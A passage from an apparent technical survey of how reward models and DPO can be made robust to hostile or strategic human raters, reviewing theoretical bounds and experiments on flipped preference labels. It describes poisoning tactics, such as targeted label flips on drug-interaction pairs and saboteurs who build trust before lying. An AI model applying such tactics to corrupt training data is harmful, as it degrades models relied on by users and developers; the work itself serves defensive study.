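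| Ten per cent of raters are hostile | Unavoidable error, one label each | Error of the median, 100 labels each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile raters join the honest ones | 5.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Hostile raters replace any honest ones they choose | 10 points | 1.3 points |

This problem is called learning from untrusted batches. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) proved that the best achievable error is of order ε/√k, or 0.01 in this example, no matter how many options raters choose among. Recruiting more raters doesn't reduce this error, but collecting four times as many labels from each rater would halve it.

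With many options, separate medians are no longer enough, because small errors on each option add up. Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm takes time exponential in the number of options, and their proof covers only ε below 1/900. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) gives polynomial-time algorithms whose error is close to the best possible. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a faster algorithm that resembles the filter but removes whole raters. Its guarantee has a constant of 100, so for ε = 10% and k = 100 the proved error bound is 1.5 on a scale where the maximum is 2. In simulations with up to 49% hostile batches, the algorithm did nearly as well as a method that knew which batches were hostile.

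The benefit disappears if the developer pools the labels and discards the identities. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves this for classifiers. If 10% of sources are hostile, any method that merges the data can have an error above 1.4% with probability greater than 1/20, however many labels it has, even when a perfect classifier exists. If the method keeps the sources separate and fewer than half are hostile, the excess error goes to zero as each source supplies more labels. The paper's method keeps a source if at least half of the other sources give similar losses to it for every classifier under consideration, then trains on all the data from the sources it kept.

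Their explicit bound is weak for realistic batches, though. With 1,000 raters, 100 labels each and ε = 10%, one term alone allows 43 percentage points of excess error at 95% confidence. Reducing that term to 4.3 points would take 10,000 labels per rater.

Batches also help when honest raters are a minority. If α is the fraction of raters who are honest, the known list-decodable algorithms for linear regression with single data points need time and data that grow exponentially with 1/α, and there is evidence that this is unavoidable. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) avoids this exponential growth by using small batches from each source. Its algorithm returns a list of order 1/α, and the error of the best entry shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the batch size.

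All these gains depend on honest raters drawing their labels from nearly the same distribution. Qiao and Valiant let each honest rater's distribution differ from the target by up to η, measured by adding up the differences in probability across the options. No method can then guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2k). In the example, this minimum is 0.007 if η is zero but 0.107 if η is 0.05, so even modest disagreement among honest raters can cancel the benefit of having 100 labels per rater.

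### Running a labelling operation

A developer should store a persistent rater identifier with every label. Published datasets often leave out even the individual labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally included only the annotators' mean scores and added the individual annotations later. The batch methods need both individual scores and identifiers that link each rater's work across items.

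For a fixed number of labels, getting more from each rater lets an adversary control the same share of raters by recruiting fewer people. If a developer buys 10,000 labels, an adversary who wants to control 10% of the raters would have to recruit ten people if there are 100 raters, but 1,000 if there are 10,000. Each identifier also has to correspond to a different real person, because if one person can open many accounts, the hostile share of accounts can be far larger than the hostile share of people.

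The timing of trusted labels matters too. In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the manager rates items only after the crowd has finished. If hostile raters knew in advance which items the manager would rate, they could rate those honestly and lie about the rest.

Trusted labels are most useful on items where the candidate models disagree. Suppose one reward model uses all the labels and another leaves out a suspicious group of raters, and the two disagree only about drug interactions, which make up 10% of the pairs. Fifty trusted labels on random pairs would include about five on drug interactions. If 73% of trusted labels favour the safer response, a majority of five is right about 88% of the time. Using all 50 on the disputed pairs would raise this to more than 99.9%.

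In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested another use of trusted labels on real preference data. They took 15,000 pairs from an Anthropic dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, or 4.17% to favour flattering ones. They then estimated how much each training pair increased the reward model's loss on a trusted set, which had 2,629 pairs for length and 171 for flattery. This detected the flipped labels better than several alternatives, including asking GPT-4o. When they applied the method to the original dataset, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. The method has no certificate, and Min and colleagues had to design each trusted set around a bias they already suspected, so a set of concise answers that can expose raters who favour length might contain nothing about warfarin.

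## Honest disagreement and strategic raters

Knowing who gave each rating exposes a hostile rater only if honest raters mostly agree. In the earlier example, honest raters chose the more cautious of two responses about half the time, so a rater who always chose it was easy to spot. But suppose the pool contains doctors, who choose the cautious response 90% of the time, and patients, who choose it 30% of the time. A hostile rater can then choose it 90% of the time and look like a doctor.

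The developer could estimate the two groups' preferences separately, so that the honest raters behind each estimate agree. This works only if the developer controls who belongs to which group. If raters report their own group, ten hostile raters in a pool of 100 could all join a group with ten honest members and make up half of it.

### A lower bound that grows with disagreement

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, give a lower bound on the error that disagreement makes unavoidable. Each of N users has a vector, which could be a gradient computed from that user's data or a list of average ratings. All the vectors lie in a ball of radius Δ, so two honest users can be as much as 2Δ apart. Of the N users, f are hostile and can submit anything, and the aim is to estimate the average of the honest vectors. No rule can guarantee a squared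 error of at most

f² / (2(N − f)²) × Δ²

With N = 100 and f = 10, this gives an error of 7.9% of Δ. According to a footnote, the proof supports a squared error almost twice as large, which raises the figure to 11%.

The proof compares two populations that produce the same data. Suppose 100 people rate a response from 0 to 10, so Δ is 5, and the developer receives ninety 0s and ten 10s. If the ten people who gave 10s are hostile, the honest average is 0. If the hostile raters are instead ten of those who gave 0s, the honest raters gave eighty 0s and ten 10s, and their average is 1.11. The developer sees the same ratings in both cases, so it has to give the same estimate. The best estimate is 0.56, which is wrong by 0.56 either way, or 11% of Δ.

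Collecting more ratings from each person helped the batch methods, but it would not help here because the 0s and 10s are settled opinions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of completing the sentence "vaccines are", which different users would still end differently however much they wrote. Recruiting more people doesn't help either if 10% of them are hostile.

Robust methods also offer little improvement in this worst case. If the developer rejects ratings outside the scale and averages the rest, ten hostile raters can cause an error of at most 2fΔ/N, or 20% of Δ. No method can guarantee an error below 11% of Δ, so even the best possible one could at most nearly halve the plain average's error.

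### Does this make large models impossible to secure?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue from this bound and similar ones for privacy to the much broader conclusion that nobody can make a large model both highly accurate and secure. They call for a moratorium on rushed deployment. Their argument about poisoning assumes that honest users disagree deeply, that accurate models need an enormous number of parameters, and that developers must train on data from people they can't vet.

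They expect Δ to grow as √d, where d is the number of parameters, so Δ would be about a million for a model with 10^12 parameters. If one user in a thousand is malicious, they calculate that this model's squared error must be at least about 10^6. The minimum distance is therefore about 1,000, or 0.1% of Δ.

The bound also describes the worst case, in which honest users disagree along a single direction and some are a million units from the centre. If honest vectors instead differed independently by about 1 in each coordinate, the radius would be the same, but no single direction would contain much of the disagreement. With a billion users, the earlier formula for the largest observed variance gives about 1,060, and the filter's error, of order σ√ε, would be about 1 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The impossibility argument therefore requires both high dimension and strong disagreement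 among honest users along shared directions, as happens when people's views on many questions follow party lines.

Results about averaging also do not fully carry over to training. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that if each user's loss is the squared distance from that user's vector, training amounts to averaging. A method that secured every learning problem would therefore have to secure averaging. This rules out a universal guarantee, but guarantees for particular tasks may still be possible. Two models with distant parameters can also behave almost identically, so an error in parameters is not a measure of harm.

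*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) makes a more direct case against large models. It studies linear and logistic regression trained with two robust ways of combining gradients, the geometric median and the clipped mean (which shrinks long gradients before averaging). With H honest examples, P poisoned ones and at least 169H²/P² parameters, an attacker can make training stall at any model they choose. If 1% of the data are poisoned, about 1.7 million parameters are enough. In high dimensions, each honest gradient is nearly perpendicular to the direction that would improve the model, but an attacker can aim every poisoned gradient precisely, so one poisoned example can outweigh about √D honest ones, where D is the number of parameters.

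But this result requires the attacker to choose the inputs as well as the labels. Hoang suggests that label flips alone are about √D times less harmful, so the result is more worrying for a vendor who writes responses than for a rater who only compares them. The theorem also assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, and its constants require millions of honest examples, so it doesn't cover a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs. In Hoang's experiments on simulated data and small images, using fewer input features made the model less expressive but gave the attacker less to exploit.

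Open participation is the easiest premise for a developer to change. It was realistic for the early training of large language models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that social media conversations made up half of the training data for one Google model, and web pages another 27%. Preference data and safety verdicts usually come from a much smaller group, whom the developer can vet. Reducing hostile raters from ten in 100 to one lowers the unavoidable error from 11% of Δ to 1%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend certifying data providers and building secure datasets of human judgements, but they doubt that fine-tuning on a small reliable dataset can guarantee good behaviour on unexpected prompts.

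Narrower questions reduce Δ. If a developer asks whether responses are "safe", honest raters' failure rates might range from 10% to 50%, so Δ is 20 percentage points and ten hostile raters in 100 cause an unavoidable error of 2.2 points. If the developer asks whether a response recommends a drug that interacts with warfarin, the rates might differ by 4 points, and the unavoidable error falls to 0.22 points. People still disagree about what counts as safe, but the person who writes the rubric now settles that disagreement.

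A developer can also reduce Δ by removing raters whose answers look odd, but this may change the result even if no rater is hostile. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some dishonest raters misreport their preferences to make the model suit their own taste better, rather than to damage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with k raters, each with a different reward function. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they prefer by misreporting.

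One of their examples has two raters and two policies. The first rater cares only about one feature of responses, such as detail, and the second only about another, such as caution. Policy A scores 0.5 on both features, while policy B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. If both raters are honest, A wins with an average reward of 0.5 against B's 0.375. But if the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A's apparent average falls to 0.25 and B wins with the same 0.375. The first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

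A single rater can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten raters each value policy A at 0.1 and policy B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B's responses are also full of bullet points, which no one cares about. If the eleventh rater pretends to value the bullet points at 1, B's total rises to 1.01 and it narrowly beats A. The total true reward drops from 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to show that a rater can manipulate Pessimistic Social Welfare, a research method that estimates each rater's rewards separately and maximises a cautious estimate of their average. They also show that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to maximise the reward of the worst-off rater.

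Most developers pool all labels and fit one reward model, which limits how much a single rater can exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model with a lottery that picks a random rater for each prompt and copies that rater's choice. They prove that the two methods give every rater the same average welfare if rewards are linear in known features, the training prompts match those in use, and the model samples its responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

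Suppose 100 raters supply equal numbers of labels, and one of them has a reward gap of 1 in favour of the cautious response. An honest rater with this gap would choose that response 73% of the time. Choosing it every time adds 27 percentage points to the rater's own rate and, because the rater has one hundredth of the weight, 0.27 points to the response's overall probability in the lottery. If raters already choose their preferred response every time, they cannot exaggerate their preferences, and pooled training becomes strategyproof.

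This protection is weaker in practice because RLHF pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring responses instead of sampling in proportion to the votes. A shift of 0.27 points could then reverse a close contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that pooled training implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. When comparing several responses, a rater can therefore also help a favourite by ranking its closest rival below responses that are actually worse.

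### A median of the raters' preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any completely strategyproof method with k raters can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. When three or more outcomes are possible, the only deterministic voting rules that no voter can manipulate are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always decides. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite policy worth 1 to them, and all value the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a dictator, even one chosen at random, would pick their own favourite, which is worth about 1 in total.

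Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature independently, for example by making responses more cautious without making them any less detailed. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weight on every feature from that rater's labels alone.
2. Put a confidence region around each estimate.
3. For each policy, find the lowest reward it could have if each feature's weight were the median of weights drawn from the raters' regions.
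4. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

If five raters' weights on caution are −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the median is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the first rater claimed a weight of −100. Because the features are independent, the policy makes responses as cautious as possible when the median is positive and as incautious as possible when it is negative. A rater who wants more caution therefore has no reason to exaggerate. If the median is positive, responses are already as cautious as possible, and if it is negative, raising a weight that is already positive doesn't change the median.

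This reasoning is exact only if the developer knows the weights that the raters report. With a limited number of labels, a rater's small positive weight might look negative, so exaggerating can still help. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is at most a constant times

κ√((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per rater, and κ measures how well the rater's data cover all possible policies. The data have to cover every policy because a lie might lead to any of them.

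With 10 features, 100 raters, 1,000 labels per rater and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.13. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the proof multiplies this by about five to account for noise in the labels, giving about 0.7 before including κ and another unspecified constant. The theorem therefore does not rule out a substantial incentive to lie, even with this many labels. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound.

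The bound on policy quality is weaker still. Leaving out constants and the coverage factor, the shortfall in average reward is at most

√(d log(k/δ)/k) + k√((d + log(k/δ))/n)

In the same example, the first term is 0.87 and the second is 13, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take about 18 million labels from each rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a shortfall of order √(d/n), but that is only 0.1 here, so the factor of k may come from the proof and not from the method.

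The first term is supposed to shrink as more raters join because the median approaches the average, but this requires the distribution of weights to be symmetric or close to it. If 90% of raters give caution a weight of 0.1 and 10% give it −2, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.11, no matter how many raters there are. Using the median would then make responses more cautious, even though less caution would give a higher average reward.

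Other strategyproof rules also neglect strong minority preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that raters have no reason to lie if the developer settles each prompt by a vote between two responses and counts only which one each rater prefers. The random lottery is one such rule, and it can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a few people care intensely about something most people mildly oppose. The loss is small when preferences are similar. On four real datasets, including one in which 2,387 people compared responses from language models, the lottery lost a limited share of the achievable welfare.

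### The incentive to lie and the damage from lying

Strategyproofness protects against raters who would lie to get a policy they like. It does not limit the damage from raters who want a bad policy or who lie for no good reason. The table shows the difference for 100 raters who together choose one score from 0 to 10, where each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own view.

| Rule | Can a rater gain by lying? | Most that one hostile rater can do |
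| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed rater decides | No | Set any score, if that rater is the hostile one |
| A randomly chosen rater decides | No | Set any score, 1% of the time |
| Average | Yes | Move the score by 0.1 |
| Median | No | Usually very little, but 5 points if the others split almost evenly between 0 and 10 |

Averaging the ratings gives nearly every rater a reason to exaggerate, but it limits how much any one of them can change the result. If the rule instead always follows the same rater, known as a dictator, that rater has no reason to lie but can do unlimited damage.

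Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their bound on policy quality only for raters who are honest or who follow a strategy that is always at least as good for them as any other. The median they use still limits sabotage when honest raters largely agree. If 80 of 90 honest raters want more caution and ten want less, ten hostile raters who ask for less caution lose by 80 to 20. But if the honest raters split 48 to 42, the hostile raters change the result to 48 to 52, and the policy switches from the most cautious possible to the least cautious possible. They can do this without exaggerating, and their labels look identical to those of the 42 honest raters who want less caution.

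*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful opinions when no correct answer is available to check them against. One kind, output agreement, pays raters when their answers match. This discourages careless work, but it also gives an honest rater with an unusual view a reason to hide it. A saboteur who cares more about influencing the model than about the fee can give up the payment.

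*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting workers' weights over time so that truthful feedback earns them more influence or pay in the long run. A patient saboteur could label honestly until their weight is high and then start lying.

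## Learning a reward or policy from corrupted comparisons

A developer who can't tell which raters are hostile can still limit the effect of false labels during training. Several methods pool everyone's comparisons, assume that at most a share ε of them is corrupt, and come with a proof about the resulting reward model or policy. Nearly all the proofs assume that the reward is linear. This means that a response's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as its length or the number of warnings it contains, and training only has to find the weights.

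### Dropping the least plausible labels

Mandal and colleagues fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the weights θ that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The trimmed version also chooses which pairs to count. It looks for the weights θ and the set S, containing a 1 − ε share of the pairs, that together maximise

Σ log P(label of pair i, given θ), summed over the pairs i in S

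Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It keeps the 1 − ε share of pairs whose labels are most probable under the current weights, then refits the weights to those pairs. It stops when a round improves the log-likelihood by less than ε², so it runs for at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

Suppose that each of 10,000 pairs compares a cautious response with a careless one, and that the true reward gap is 1. Honest raters choose the cautious response about 7,311 times. An adversary who flips 500 of those choices lowers the fitted gap to 0.76. Trimming then discards 500 of the 3,189 labels that favour the careless response, and the gap rises to 0.93. Most of the discarded labels were honest, but removing them still helps restore the balance, so the method does not have to find the false ones. On clean data, however, trimming would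 discard 500 honest minority labels and raise the gap from 1 to 1.21, an error nearly as large as the one the attack causes without trimming.

Trimming fails if false labels are the majority on some topic. In the earlier drug-interaction example, the adversary's 500 labels pushed the fitted gap on 1,000 drug questions down to −0.55. At that gap, a label favouring the safer response has a loss of 1.01 and one favouring the worse response has a loss of 0.46, so any drug labels the algorithm drops will favour the safer response.

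The theorem's coverage assumption excludes this case. It requires the difference between the two responses' features to have a variance of at least 5ε in every direction, when features have length at most 1. If the drug questions have a feature to themselves and each pair's features differ by a distance of 1, the variance in that direction is 0.1, below the 0.25 required when ε = 5%.

Alternating between the two steps is enough if the adversary changes only labels. An adversary who also writes responses can give a pair extreme features, and a few such pairs can dominate the fit. Mandal and colleagues therefore remove outliers first. They use one part of the dataset to robustly estimate the covariance of the feature differences, rescale another part so that every direction has about the same variance, and run the filter for high-dimensional means on it.

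### Planning for the worst plausible reward

If the data cover every direction well, the fitted weights are close to the true ones, and the developer can hand them to a robust reinforcement learning method that chooses the policy. With poorer coverage, the weights can be badly wrong in directions where the compared responses hardly differed. Mandal and colleagues then keep a confidence set of all the weights that explain the labels nearly as well as the fitted ones. The average log-likelihood may be lower by up to

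ζ = 6εH√d + (2d/N) log(HN/δ)

where N is the number of pairs, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and H is the horizon, meaning the number of decisions in a task. Choosing one complete response is a task with H = 1.

Their method then searches for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across the weights in the set. For example, if policy A would earn 3 under one plausible reward function and −2 under another, while policy B would earn 1 and 0.5, the method chooses B. It measures rewards relative to a reference policy because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

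The confidence set can be too large to be useful. With d = 1,000, H = 1 and ε = 5%, the first term of ζ is 9.5. Setting all the weights to zero lowers the average log-likelihood by at most 0.69, so the set includes a reward function that gives every response the same reward. To exclude it, ε would have to be below about 0.4%.

### Three bounds for three kinds of coverage

Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds on the suboptimality gap between the learned policy and a good target policy. Each uses a different measure of coverage:

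- Uniform coverage means that the data vary by at least ξ in every direction of feature space.
- The relative condition number α compares the variation under the target policy with the variation in the data, and takes the worst ratio over all directions. The data need to cover only the directions that the target policy uses.
- The generalised coverage ratio ν is small if the target policy's average features lie in directions where the data vary a lot.

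Their normalisation limits each response's features to length 1 and the weights to length √d. With d = 1,000 and H = 1, rewards lie between −31.6 and 31.6, so no policy can be more than 63 worse than another, and a bound of about that size rules out no policy. In the table, constants and the coverage measures α and ν are set to 1, and ξ is set to 0.004, the largest value possible with 1,000 features.

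| Coverage measure | Bound for H = 1 | Bound is informative if ε is below | Preference pairs needed at that ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, ξ | (√d/ξ) × ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.014% | More than 5 × 10^10 |
| Relative condition number, α | d√(αε) + d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4) | 1/d = 0.1% | 10^24 |
| Generalised coverage ratio, ν | νd^(3/2)√ε | 1/d² = 0.0001% | 10^24 |

The exponent 1 − o(1) makes the uniform-coverage bound nearly linear in ε, but the o(1) term adds a factor of exp(√log(1/(2δε))), which is about 28 at the table's value of ε and 95% confidence.

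The √ε bound shrinks faster than the ε^(1/4) bound as ε falls, but it also grows much faster with the number of features, d. With 1,000 features, it is the smaller of the two only when ε is below about one in a billion. At ε = 5%, it allows a gap of about 7,000, although the largest possible gap is 63. The main advantage of the method with the √ε bound is that it needs far less computation. At ε = 1%, it would call the reinforcement learning procedure about 100 times, compared with about 10^21 times for the method with the ε^(1/4) bound.

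Setting ν to 1 is also optimistic. If the data are spread evenly over all 1,000 directions and the target policy's average features have length 1, ν is at least 62,500. ν is small only if the data already concentrate on the kind of responses the target policy gives. The bounds under weaker coverage also include a factor κ, which grows exponentially with the largest reward gap. κ is at least 4, and is about 150 when that gap is 5.

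These calculations apply only to the bounds, so a trimmed fit could still work well at ε = 5% with 10,000 pairs, even though the theorem guarantees nothing there. Mandal and colleagues have tested their methods only in preliminary simulations on a large grid world, so there is little evidence on whether the methods work for language models.

### When false labels become rarer as the data grow

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give a method called R³M that keeps every pair and gives each one a correction term. The probability that raters prefer response w to response l in pair i becomes

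σ(r(w) − r(l) + δᵢ)

where δᵢ is zero for an honest label. Training fits the reward and the corrections together, with a penalty of λ times the sum of the corrections' absolute values, which keeps most of them at zero.

For a given reward, if the recorded winner leads by less than log(1/λ − 1), the correction makes up the difference. Otherwise, it is zero. With λ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.85, so a recorded winner that trails by 2 gets a correction of 2.85, which reduces the label's influence on the reward model from 0.88 to 0.3. The correction limits every label's influence to at most λ, and a large correction marks the pair as suspicious.

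The theorem covers a finite list of prompts and responses. Apart from constants, it limits the squared error of the learned rewards to

(4s + C₀ × number of prompt–response combinations) / n

where n is the number of pairs, s is the number of corrupted ones and C₀ is a constant. The error vanishes with more data only if s grows more slowly than n. If s is √n, the term 4s/n falls from 0.04 with 10,000 pairs to 0.004 with a million. If s is 5% of n, the term stays at 0.2 forever, so the guarantee of an accurate reward doesn't cover a vendor who corrupts a constant fraction of each delivery.

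The adversary in this theorem is also weaker than the one Mandal and colleagues allow. It fixes bounded corrections in advance, and the labels are still partly random, so it can't choose which labels to reverse after seeing the honest ones. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that, in the formula as written, every correction is zero and the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The result therefore shows that sparse corruption does limited harm, but not that the corrections help.

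The evidence that these methods help comes from experiments. R³M did better than standard training on three simulated robots with three kinds of artificial labelling noise. A version of R³M for DPO did better than ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation with the Llama-2 7B language model, and kept this advantage when Bukharin and colleagues flipped labels at random.

### Comparisons that arrive during training

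In online learning, the learner chooses what raters compare next, so a false label can also affect which data it collects later. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that attempts a task once in each of K episodes and receives one comparison between that attempt and a fixed reference. An adversary sees each honest label and can flip up to C labels in total.

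Their method gives less weight to comparisons in directions where it knows little about the reward, because a false label does the most damage there. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so the adversary can't influence it. If rewards are at most about 1 in size, the total regret (the reward lost compared with always using the best policy) is at most about

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

up to constants and logarithms. Here κ is a lower limit on the slope of the preference curve, which for the sigmoid is at most 1/4. The symbol α is the share of worst outcomes that the developer cares about, so α = 1 means ordinary average reward and α = 5% means the average over the worst twentieth of outcomes.

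The first term bounds the regret from learning with honest but noisy labels, and the second adds regret for each flipped label. With d = 1,000, κ = 1/4 and α = 1, one flip can add 4,000 to the regret bound, as much as 2,000 of the worst possible episodes. If the adversary flips a constant share of the labels, the bound is informative only when that share is below about 0.05%. When only the worst twentieth of outcomes count, this threshold falls to 0.0025%.

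An adversary can cause damage proportional to d × C. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) proves this with a problem in which one of d options is better than the rest, and the adversary replaces the results of the first C comparisons involving that option with coin tosses. The adversary doesn't need to corrupt comparisons among the other options, because honest raters are indifferent among them. Suppose there are 1,000 options and C = 100. Each comparison involves two options, so 25,000 comparisons include 50,000 appearances, and at least 500 options have appeared fewer than 100 times. If the best option is one of those 500, the learner has no information about which one it is.

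Ni and Lai tested their method on a very small problem with two reward features, nine possible controllers and 6,000 episodes. With 20 flips, its average regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a version that weighted all comparisons equally. A method that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either, but its confidence sets stopped being valid. With 80 flips, they did not contain the true reward throughout training in any trial. The robust method needs an upper limit on C, the number of corrupted comparisons, in advance, and its regret guarantee no longer holds if the true number is higher.

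### Several agents with separate preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the offline results to n agents that act together and have different rewards. Each comparison has one label per agent, and an adversary may rewrite a fraction ε of the records. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The paper bounds the total amount that agents could still gain by doing so.

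The bound is again nearly linear in ε if coverage is uniform. It is of order n√ε if the data cover only an equilibrium and all single-agent deviations from it. Computing either solution is intractable in general, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for a weaker equilibrium in which agents may coordinate through shared random signals. Its bound is also of order n√ε, and its running time grows slightly faster than any polynomial.

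These √ε bounds grow as d^(3/4), compared with d^(3/2) for a single agent. With 1,000 features and one decision, they would be informative for ε up to about 3%, ignoring constants and coverage factors. The comparison is not quite fair, because these bounds require stronger coverage: the data must cover every departure by one agent. With only one agent, that would mean covering every policy, whereas the single-agent bound requires good coverage only of the target policy.

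### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Yang and colleagues defend DPO against label flips with Trim-K, which discards pairs according to how much damage flipping their labels could do, without trying to judge which labels are false.

For a log-linear policy, let v be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let β be the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model currently gives the recorded choice a probability of 73%, the pair's gradient is −0.27βv, and flipping the label changes it to +0.73βv. At 90%, the two gradients are −0.10βv and +0.90βv. The flip changes the gradient by βv in both cases, and this change stays the same throughout training.

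The developer can therefore calculate the possible effect of each flip before training starts. A flip reverses the sign of v but doesn't change its length, so the score β‖v‖ is the same whether or not an attacker has flipped the pair. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the top K, most for the highest scores.

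The proof compares Trim-K on attacked labels with ordinary DPO on clean ones, both from the same starting point. At any point in training, their gradients differ by at most Δ, which satisfies

Δ ≤ (Kc + sum of the K highest scores)/N + Kc/(N − K)

where c is the highest score among the pairs that remain. The first term is the cost of discarding honest data, and the second is the effect of flips among the remaining pairs. The parameters of the two models then stay within a distance of

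Δ/μ

of each other however long training lasts. Here μ is the curvature of the training loss, a measure of how strongly the data pull the parameters back after a disturbance. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, even a small persistent push can move the parameters a long way.

In high dimensions the loss must be nearly flat in some direction. With 10,000 pairs, K = 500, β = 1 and every v of length 1, Δ can be as large as 0.15. The curvature μ is at most one quarter of the variance of v in its least variable direction. With 1,000 features, that variance is at most 1/1,000, so μ is at most 0.00025 and the bound on the distance is at least 610.

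In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, clean training moved the parameters by only about 20. If training stays within 20 of the starting point, two models can be at most 40 apart, so a bound of 610 is vacuous. That bound also assumes a factor of one quarter, which applies only when the model gives two responses equal chances of being preferred. The theorem instead uses the factor's smallest possible value in the training region, which is about 2 × 10^(−9) for a radius of 20, so the actual bound is about 70 billion.

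The bound can be informative for small problems. With five features, a training radius of 1 and K = 100, it limits the distance to 0.77, whereas the largest possible distance is 2.

Yang and colleagues also consider adding a penalty of (λ/2) × (distance from the starting parameters)². This increases the curvature to μ + λ but also increases Δ by up to λR, where R is the training radius. With λ = 0.001, the value used in their experiments, the limit in the 1,000-feature example falls from 70 billion to about 170, which is still vacuous. A much larger λ would make the limit informative, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much.

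### Trim-K on three preference datasets

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. Yang and colleagues turned each response into 384 features with a small, fixed language model and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table gives the divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learned on clean labels, so zero means a perfect match.

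| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Flips aimed at a target policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with distance penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with distance penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

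Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 is the cost of discarding 30% of the data, and Trim-K had the same score on clean labels when the developer wrongly expected an attack. (The zeros in the table assume that the developer knows there is no attack and sets K to zero.)

Trim-K did worse than undefended DPO against the targeted attack. The attacker chose flips whose effects on the gradient added up in the direction the attacker wanted. Trim-K removed only 42% of these flipped pairs, and it also discarded many honest pairs that would have counteracted the rest.

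Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, adding HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences from Anthropic, and UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from AI feedback. The divergences in the next table cover only two responses per prompt, so they can't be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
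| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

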